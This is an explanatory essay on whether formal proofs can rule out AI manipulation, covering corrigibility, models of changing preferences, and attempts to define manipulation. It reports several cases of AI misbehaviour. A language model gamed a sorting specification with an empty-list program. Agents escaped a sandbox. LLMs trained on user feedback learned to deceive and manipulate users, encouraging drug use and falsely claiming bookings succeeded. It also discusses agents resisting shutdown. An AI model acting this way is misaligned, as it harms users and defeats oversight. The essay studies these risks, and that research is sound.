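# Can formal guarantees rule out AI manipulation? The arguments for and against

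## What a formal guarantee is and where critics say it fails

A formal guarantee is a proof that a system satisfies a stated property in every case that a stated model allows. Computer scientists call producing such proofs formal verification, and have applied it to compilers, the core of an operating system and other software whose failure would be expensive. Some researchers now want to extend it to AI, so that a powerful system would come with a proof that it cannot do certain kinds of harm.

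Other researchers doubt that proofs can cover all the harms that matter. Their hardest example is manipulation, which is influence on a person's beliefs or desires that we consider illegitimate. Researchers disagree about whether that definition can be made exact, and much of the argument about formal guarantees depends on the answer.

### A proof about a sorting program

The parts of a formal guarantee are easy to see in a program that puts numbers in order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on program proofs, presents one about ten lines long. The program sets aside the first number in a list, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first number where it belongs.

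Before anyone can prove this program correct, someone has to write down what "correct" means. That precise statement is the specification. For a program $f$, the chapter gives it as

$$\forall \ell:\quad \mathrm{Permutation}(\ell, f(\ell)) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{sorted}(f(\ell)).$$

This means that, for any input list $\ell$, the output list has the same items and is in order. "In order" also needs a definition. A list with no items or one item is in order. A longer list is in order if its first item is no larger than its second and the list from the second item onwards is in order.

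The world model is the mathematical description of the surroundings in which the property holds. In this small model, lists are finite sequences of whole numbers of any size, and the programming language carries out each line by fixed rules. It leaves out memory chips and power supplies. The chapter discusses the program's running time and storage use but proves nothing about either, so the guarantee does not cover them.

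The proof has two parts, one for each half of the specification. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) divides the proof of a more elaborate sorting method in the same way. The part about order has two steps. First, the empty list is in order. Second, if the program has already put the tail of a list in order, inserting one more number at the right place keeps it in order. These two steps cover every list, because any list can be built from the empty list by adding one item at a time. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically, then confirms that no step is missing.

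Without the requirement that the items stay the same, a program that always returned an empty list would count as a correct sorter. Something close to this happened in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof to match each. One specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing the duplicates. It required the output to be in order and an item to appear in the output exactly when it appears in the input and occurs once in the output. A language model submitted a program that always returns an empty list. For an empty output, both sides of that "exactly when" are false for every item, so the condition holds. The proof was valid, and the proof checker accepted it. An earlier edition of *Insertion Sort* warns students that "you can't prove that you have the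 right specification".

### Proof and testing

The file with the faulty specification also contained a commented-out test with a sample input and its expected output. Running that test would have exposed the mistake. But tests check only the inputs someone tries, which is the usual reason for wanting proofs.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the safety of a program $P$ as

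$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

meaning that for every input $x$ and every number of steps $s$, running $P$ on $x$ for $s$ steps produces no violation. A passed test settles this for one input and one number of steps. No finite collection of passed tests settles it for the rest. A real machine does have finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all, but $n$ bits of memory allow up to $2^n$ states and a real machine has billions of bits.

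A proof avoids enumerating a program's runs, usually by using an invariant. An invariant is a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Each of these three conditions concerns one state or one step, so a person can prove it from the code without following any run, and together they cover every run. Kang and Kim contrast this with an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together several vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

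*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tests can miss in ordinary programming. The researchers took 500 real software issues, produced formal specifications for the correct fixes, and had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, attempt the repairs. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test were still flawed. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%. Asking it to write its own specification did not help, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The others typically covered only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues accept that no formal guarantee can cover the step from what people intend to what the specification states.

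A finished proof therefore rests on assumptions outside it. Kang and Kim list four: the program that checks the proof must be sound, the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. These assumptions are easy to accept for a sorting program but harder to accept for a system that is itself searching for ways to score well.

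### Optimising systems and corrigibility

An optimising system searches for the actions that score highest on some measure. That measure is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, as passing the tests stands in for working code. Such searches turn up solutions that nobody had in mind. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator. One of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

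Soares and colleagues worried about a capable agent whose makers had given it the wrong goal. If the makers change the goal, the agent will usually do worse by its current one, so it gains by resisting, and it could resist by deceiving or manipulating them. Corrigibility is the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, and the 2015 definition has four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses "operators" in its version of the rule against manipulation, which is the better word because the person who can shut the system down may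 not have written any of its code.

For the mathematics, Soares and colleagues narrowed the subject to an agent with a single shutdown button. They set out five desiderata for its utility function, the rule by which the agent scores outcomes:

1. It must reward shutting down when someone presses the button.
2. It must not reward the agent for preventing a press.
3. It must not reward the agent for pressing the button itself or causing someone else to press it.
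4. It must reward building other agents only in so far as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it must have the agent pursue the ordinary goal that the programmers gave it.

The ban on causing a press of the shutdown button exists because an agent that gets too high a reward for shutting down gains by provoking its programmers into pressing the button, perhaps by doing deliberate damage. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping the button unpressed. None of the utility functions that Soares and colleagues examined met all five desiderata.

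Manipulation has its own clause in the four-part definition, but the formal list doesn't name it. The list covers manipulation only as one means of preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button. In one theorem, Soares and colleagues model a "manipulative action" as one that sets back the agent's ordinary goal but makes a press less likely. They add that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subsystem obey shutdown commands, and its programmers might then feel reassured and leave the button alone. The agent's action would fit the description, though nobody would call it manipulation.

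### Disabling the button and talking the owner round

Suppose an owner wants to shut down an AI that must not block its shutdown button. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the AI can prevent the shutdown by disabling the button or by talking the owner out of wanting to press it.

A specification against disabling the button takes one line. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, writes it for a simple game between an AI assistant and a human as

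$$\mathrm{ButtonFunctional}(S) := \mathbf{1}\big[f(S, w(a), \mathrm{OFF}) \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{sd}}\big].$$

Here $f$ gives the next state of the world, $w(a)$ means the assistant waits for approval before taking action $a$, OFF is the human's reply, and $\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{sd}}$ is the set of states in which the assistant is off. The expression equals 1 if waiting and then receiving OFF leads to a state in that set, and 0 otherwise. Even this expression requires someone to define the set. Soares and colleagues ask what shutting down would mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building, when immediately stopping the heavy machinery could endanger people nearby.

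There is no comparable line for persuading the owner not to press the button. A rule that the AI's words must not affect the owner's decision would forbid it to warn that a crane is holding a load over the street. A rule against false statements is easy to write in a small model, and Nayebi includes one, but an AI could follow it by carefully selecting true statements, which might still keep the owner from pressing the button. The owner wants a rule that allows advice and prevents manipulation, and writing one requires knowing how to tell them apart.

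Safety properties divide into three classes by how fully people can specify them. A formally specifiable property, such as the working button, has a statement that a computer can work with and that some program can meet. An informally specifiable property can be stated in mathematics or careful prose, but nobody can turn the statement into something computable. For example, one could define manipulation as pushing a person away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. This definition is clear enough, but no computer can carry out the reflection. In practice, the difference between these two classes may be the amount of effort required, since a property that takes ten times the engineering effort is out of reach for most teams. The remaining properties cannot be specified at all. Formal verification applies only to formally specifiable properties, and people disagree about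 which class manipulation belongs to.

### Four claims

People who say that proof cannot rule out AI manipulation may have any of four claims in mind, and the claims need different evidence.

The most radical objection is that nobody can define the harm. Byrnes makes this objection, arguing that our idea of manipulation depends on a confused picture of free will. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He expects that any general intelligence has to keep its own parts from manipulating one another, which suggests to him that a natural definition exists, though he admits he cannot state it. He calls this kind of definition a True Name, meaning one that still captures the intended concept when something optimises hard against it.

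Another objection is that even if a definition is possible, a nearly right one breaks under optimisation. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty for deception merely leads the agent to search for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition does not cover. Nayebi responds with a theorem that the probability of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to the error in the learned definitions. But the theorem assumes that this error is small in every situation the game allows, and an optimising system would search for the situations where it is large.

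A third claim is that no procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is safe. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a version of this from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Kang and Kim accept the mathematics but reply that it does not rule out proving a particular program safe. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, concludes in his reply to Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers should design systems with a safety proof in mind.

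Dickson argues that a proof about a model does not guarantee what will happen in the world, because the model may leave out whatever goes wrong. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI dispute this. Their programme would pair an AI system with an explicit world model and a proof.

### A strong thesis and a weaker one

These claims support two conclusions. The stronger is that no formal guarantee against manipulation is possible. The weaker is that proof alone is not enough, and that anyone who relies on a guarantee also needs tests, monitoring and judgement about what the proof assumes.

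Of the four claims, only the one about definition would establish the strong thesis by itself, since without a specification there is nothing to prove. Byrnes offers it as his current guess, and he allows that a definition might exist but be useless in practice. Under the other three claims, a guarantee may still be possible. Even if nearly right definitions break, someone may still find one that is exactly right. If the model may not fit the world, the guarantee is conditional on the fit, as every guarantee in engineering is. And Pérez-Acle expressly denies that his theorem makes screening programs hopeless. A gatekeeper cannot classify every program correctly, but it can sometimes work from a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

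People on both sides accept the weaker thesis. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Kang and Kim regard proof as the only route to real assurance, but they also hold that a proof establishes none of the four conditions it depends on. The two sides mainly disagree about how much guarantees can cover. For manipulation, that depends first on whether anyone can write the specification.

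## How optimisation produces manipulation that nobody asked for

An assistant that talks to someone every day can change what that person wants, but specifications for AI assistants usually treat what people want as fixed. If developers train the assistant to satisfy the person, changing the person may be the easiest way to score well. A system has an influence incentive when it can score higher by changing the person who judges it. This incentive can arise without a malicious developer or a hostile system.

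In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a user called Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she may ask for later. In their example, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than repeatedly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and she goes back to fast food without guilt. She is sincerely satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

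### A model in which preferences can change

The standard model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a certain number of steps, called the horizon.

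Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person rates the AI's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. Under this rule, the AI's action at one step can influence the person's cognitive state, and so change the ratings the AI receives at the next step.

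Two versions of the same person can now disagree about the same action. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every version that the person could become:

$$\nexists\, \pi \;\text{ such that }\; \forall \theta \in \Theta:\quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

If all the versions share a best policy, that policy is the natural choice. Otherwise someone has to decide whose ratings count.

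Someone still has to make this decision even if a single reward function takes the person's cognitive state as an input, like any other fact about the world. They must choose whether to score a step according to the person as they were before the action, as they are after it, or as they are at some other time. Carroll and colleagues prove that after this choice the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, provided the state may record the whole history. The usual theorems then apply, but they don't help anyone make the choice.

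### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob rates the conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at +10, while Bob the conspiracy theorist rates them at +100 and −100. Each version applies his own ratings to every step, including steps at which he would be the other version. No policy is best for both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

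Suppose the designers score each step by the ratings Bob gives at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

It is appealing because the Bob of each moment is the one who lives through that moment. It is also close to what many recommender systems optimise. They add up clicks or other engagement, and each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

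Bob begins as his ordinary self, so the first act of influence scores −100. Each later one scores +100, because Bob has become a conspiracy theorist by then and rates it as one. Over $H$ steps, constant influence scores $-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$, while doing nothing scores $10H$. The difference is $90H - 200$, so influence scores lower over one or two steps and higher over three or more.

| Steps | Do nothing | Always influence, by Bob's ratings at each step | Always influence, by Bob's original ratings |
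|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob scores eight times as high over ten steps as leaving him alone. The same ten actions score very badly by the ratings Bob started with. The objective contains no instruction to persuade anyone, but a search for the highest total finds the influence because Bob's mind is one of the things the system can change.

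This does not depend on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for processes with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back from the second state to the first. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best long-run average without it by some fixed margin, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. The system loses reward once, when it makes the change, and gains reward at every later step. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't cover him, but the same arithmetic applies.

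A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off, since he enjoys nine of the ten steps. This assumes that ratings from different versions of Bob are on a common scale and that welfare adds up over time, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The reply is weaker against another of the paper's examples. The unchanged person rates being left alone at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person rates them at 25 and 20, so both versions prefer being left alone. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person once and then stopping scores 0 + 25 = 25. Maximising real-time reward therefore means influencing the person, even though neither version wants that.

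If ordinary Bob can rate the first act far below −100 because he would spend many later steps as a conspiracy theorist, conspiracy-theorist Bob can also adjust his ratings to the length of the horizon. Each would then keep making his ratings more extreme to outweigh the other's.

### Judging by the preferences people start with

The obvious fix is to score every step by the person's initial preferences, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so that changing those preferences does not directly increase the reward. If Bob starts as his ordinary self, this works, and the best policy is to leave him alone.

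If the developers learn Bob's ratings after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the policy that scores best on those ratings will keep him one, and will convert him again if he returns to his ordinary self. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not undo it, because he will give the same answers if he is still a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences. The chatbot would go on encouraging those patterns, even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

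Optimising for a person's initial preferences does not even reliably prevent an AI from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. His AI assistant can push him into it. Once he is a poet, his preferences change, and he dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step. The assistant keeps pushing because it still acts on his original preferences, which rank this outcome highest.

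### What a shorter horizon fixes

Another remedy, based on the table for Bob, is to train the system to look no more than two steps ahead. A shorter horizon removes some incentives to influence people. If changing someone takes twenty steps, a system trained on ten-step episodes never gets to do it. Influence that lowers reward now and raises it later, as with Bob, also stops being worthwhile.

But a short horizon leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets an immediate click and leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. It is the best choice at a horizon of one step, but over a longer horizon the lost trust counts against it, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon may in turn reward other kinds of influence, such as recommendations that build a habit. Carroll and colleagues construct a process in which influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15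 steps and for no others. A designer who wants to remove every influence incentive therefore cannot rely on any one horizon.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it chose each one by predicting how long the user would watch during the whole session. If engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. A proof that assumed a one-step horizon would not apply to it.

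Ward, Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with causal diagrams in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. People have to see what a system does before they can rate it, so there is a causal path from the system's behaviour, through the person's mind, to the rating. The path exists even in a single interaction, such as when someone reads a post and decides whether to like it. Adding a second AI to advise the person may make manipulation harder, but the path remains, and the first system now also gains by deceiving the adviser. However, Ward and colleagues also describe objectives that remove the incentive to manipulate by using the feedback the person would have given if the system hadn't influenced them.

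### Eight objectives compared

To compare objectives, Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different probability distribution over the person's sequence of cognitive states than doing nothing would. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. The definition of influence is deliberately broad. It includes accidental side effects and does not distinguish a good teacher's influence from a con artist's.

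They then work through eight objectives, most of which have rough counterparts in existing systems or earlier research.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converted, if there are three or more steps | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted, even in one step | Ignores what the person wanted before the influence |
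| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Lock-in; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Left alone | Pushes Derek into poetry; serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with all influence forbidden | Left alone | Allows only inaction in most of the examples |
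| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Left alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Serves clickbait; less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version they choose | Someone has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward permits the most influence. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. An answer can win the comparison by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving something out.

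ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, takes the opposite approach. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every version of the person to rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

$\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward by the ratings of version $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the objective selects one that no other passing policy can beat for one version without doing worse for another. This permits some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case, his ordinary self vetoes the conspiracy theories,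 so the AI can only do nothing.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD matter most for formal guarantees, because each includes an exact condition that someone could prove a policy meets within a given model. Constrained real-time reward requires that the policy never alter how the person would have developed, and ParetoUD requires that no version of the person rate the policy below inaction. Neither condition is equivalent to an absence of manipulation. The first also forbids the work of tutors and therapists. The second gives a veto to every version the person could become, including versions that only a manipulator would bring about, and such a version may well veto help that the others want.

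Both conditions also assume that the AI has a meaningful way to do nothing, and that the designers know every version's ratings and how each action would change the person. No developer knows these things about real users. Carroll and colleagues argue that their idealised assumptions strengthen their conclusion, since choosing an objective remains hard even for someone who knows all the ratings exactly.

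### The same numbers with a different story

The most important result for formal guarantees comes from an example in an appendix. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she rates nudges at +100, including nudges to her tired self, and being left alone at −100.

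The states, actions, transitions and rewards are exactly the same as in Bob's case, and only the story is different. Yet many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone but might well be right to nudge Diana, because her energised self seems the better judge of what is good for her. If both judgements are correct, no objective that depends only on the mathematical structure can be right in both cases. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a single system that starts at random in one of the two situations. Any general objective will make it behave wrongly in at least one of them.

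A proof about a policy uses only the structure of the model. So if a theorem in this model implies that the nudge for Diana is acceptable, it also implies that the conspiracy theories for Bob are acceptable, and a proof checker would accept both proofs.

The result is conditional, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They are not certain that Diana's trainer should nudge her, since this overrides what she currently wants and might be paternalistic. Someone could also object that the model is incomplete. A richer model might record that the conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana once asked for help with exercise, and could then distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues answer that nobody can collect every morally relevant fact and turn it into states and rewards, especially for a system that deals with millions of different situations. The objection does show that a solution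 would need a model of how the influence works, so that a specification can refer to it. But someone still has to decide which facts about the influence make it illegitimate, and this is the same question as how to define manipulation.

The paper concludes that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change, but it is cautiously optimistic that AI systems might still manage acceptable trade-offs. People help their friends, pupils and patients in mostly acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve. The paper compares this to voting, which societies use despite theorems showing that no method of combining preferences has every desirable property. This is a reasonable hope for building useful assistants, but it offers less to someone who wants a proof, because a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as acceptable.

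### Training on user feedback

The examples so far are small models on paper. In 2024 researchers tested whether ordinary training produces the same behaviour in a language model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in repeated rounds of conversation, rating and retraining. Other language models played the users. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts and covered four kinds of use:

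- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but the users could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and users went ahead far more often.
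- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers had not rewarded manipulation as such, and in most of these settings the original model had behaved almost entirely well. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

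They then made the therapy chats more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when just 2% did so, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while giving other users sensible advice. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll's (2024) talk about the experiment, describes one user, Pedro, whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the chatbot's memory. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model in the 2% case, because such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

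The countermeasures worked less well than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking chats, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to catch. In effect, the filter covered only lying, so training still reinforced another harmful way of earning good ratings.

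These conversations were only one or two exchanges long, which suggests that short horizons do not remove the incentive to manipulate. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant further increase in harm. They attributed this to a weak training method, so the experiment cannot show what long-horizon training would do.

The experiment only partly matches the theory of changing preferences. In the therapy chats, the model found and exploited users whose ratings were already unreliable, and the users did not change. The advice chats are closer to Bob's case, since users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, but the researchers call that setup unrealistic. The main weakness is that the experiment had no real users. As partial support, the researchers cite a 2024 user study by Wen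 and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. The 2% result also helps, because only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the simulated ones.

### Evidence from real users since 2024

A commercial case followed within months, in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Because several changes went in at once, the episode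 does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it shows that a real product was trained partly on the kind of signal Williams and colleagues had studied in simulation.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extend the question from single users to audiences, and report that language models become misaligned when they compete for an audience. They also cite growing evidence that results from simulated people can carry over to real ones, which is relevant to the main doubt about the 2024 experiment.

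Meta has since published a detailed account of training for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta could not optimise engagement directly, so it trained reward models, which predict what people will prefer, and then trained the chat model to score well on them. Seven of the eight publicly released versions raised engagement in week-long controlled tests, by up to 19.4% on the paper's measure of engagement depth.

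A reward model trained on user traffic favoured the twelfth version's answers more than 70% of the time, yet engagement among real users fell. The team concluded that the model had overfitted, meaning that it was producing answers the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat any such win rate above 65% as a warning. Optimisation had made the reward model a poor proxy for engagement, and the tests on real users revealed the problem. But those tests measured engagement, so they would not detect a version that raised engagement by changing what users want. Nie and colleagues also tracked twelve characteristics of the model's responses, covering refusals, formatting, tone and quality, but none of these measures changes in the users.

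Research on companionship suggests that such changes happen. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents work by the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants. In the studies that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, a pattern resembling addiction. Systems that made moderate attempts to build a relationship produced the strongest attachment. Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences may select for the features that cause this. If a developer measures success by how often people come back, a system with this effect will score well.

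## Attempts to define manipulation exactly

A companion chatbot that makes its users dependent changes what they want, and so does a good piano teacher. A specification against manipulation needs a rule that distinguishes the two. Philosophers have proposed such rules for human manipulators, and alignment researchers have proposed mathematical ones.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes two standards for judging definitions of manipulation. On the narrow standard, a definition should capture every case of manipulation and nothing else. On the broad standard, it also matters whether people can apply the definition and what happens when they do. The definition behind a formal guarantee has to meet both. If it leaves out some kinds of manipulation, a system can use those kinds and still have a valid proof, and if it counts ordinary advice as manipulation, only useless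 systems will pass.

### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

One of the most influential definitions of manipulation is influence that the target is not aware of, or could not easily become aware of. This correctly separates manipulation from open argument and from threats, which work only if the target notices them. It also fits an example in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), in which a recommender system nudges people into a long video series. They keep watching because of the hours they have already put in, and may well mistake this for interest.

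Klenk's counterexample to defining manipulation as hidden influence is an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing. The buyers may know what the agent is doing and still be influenced by it. Designers use the term "roach motel" for a subscription that is easy to start and tiring to cancel, and people stuck in one usually know this. The definition is also too broad, because a lot of harmless influence works through mental processes that nobody notices.

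It is also unclear whether what has to be hidden is the goal of the influence, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the message. If it is the last of these, any AI-written text without a label is manipulative. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if exposing an influence is enough to stop it being manipulation, victims become responsible for preventing manipulation by learning to spot it.

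A rival definition is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. This covers guilt-tripping someone into giving to charity, which works through emotion rather than deliberation. But it misses peer pressure that works on someone who has weighed the costs of refusing quite accurately. It is also too broad, because people accept most of what others tell them without thinking it over. A tourist who follows a local's directions without reasoning about them hasn't been manipulated.

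Some researchers join several criteria with "or", so that influence is manipulative if it works by bypassing reason, by trickery or by pressure. The combined definition misses fewer cases, but it includes every false alarm that any one of the criteria produces. It also hides differences that matter to an engineer, since a label may expose hidden influence but does nothing to reduce pressure.

Klenk doubts that any test for manipulation could work by looking at the words alone. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a manipulative guilt trip or an innocent conversation. If he is right, proving which sentences a system can produce would not show whether it manipulates people. The specification would also have to cover why the system chose those sentences.

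### Definitions based on the influencer's aims

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as intending to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This definition covers a scammer who poses as a relative and asks for money. It has trouble with software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs whichever sells most, because the winning page may be full of manipulative design even though nobody intended to trick anyone. An AI system may also have no intentions, or none that anyone can detect.

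Klenk therefore prefers a criterion of indifference. By this criterion, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose it in order to reveal reasons to the target. A recommender system that picks posts because they hold attention meets this description, whatever its designers intended. As a rough test, Klenk suggests comparing the system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation.

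This definition is one of the more promising candidates for a specification because it refers to what a system optimises, which developers partly control. But nobody has defined "revealing reasons" precisely enough to compute the comparison. Klenk also concedes that generative AI might be manipulative by definition. The definition has a problem when applied to people as well. Klenk gives dressing up for a job interview as an example of harmless influence, yet an applicant who wears a good suit is aiming at an effect and gives the employer little reason to hire them.

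### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues set out four properties that a definition of manipulation might use, and find difficulties with each. They do not commit to a definition.

| Property | Meaning | What it gets right | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The system scores higher in training by changing the person | A recommender gains by making users more predictable | A language model copies manipulative lines from novels with no reward for doing so |
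| Intent | The system chooses the influence by something like planning | A system that misleads someone once, while trying actions at random, does not count | Nobody can reliably read the plans of a language model |
| Covertness | The person does not know how the system is trying to change them | Influence that someone knows about and accepts is persuasion | The estate agent's cookies |
| Harm | The person ends up worse off than without the action | A tutor who changes a pupil's beliefs about mathematics does not count | A default on an organ-donor form, which greatly raises registrations through inertia |

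Definitions based on incentives come closest to being provable. Anyone can check a causal diagram, like those of Ward and colleagues, for a path from the system's decision through the person's mind to the system's score. But drawing the right diagram for a real training process is hard, and a system without the incentive may still manipulate people by imitation.
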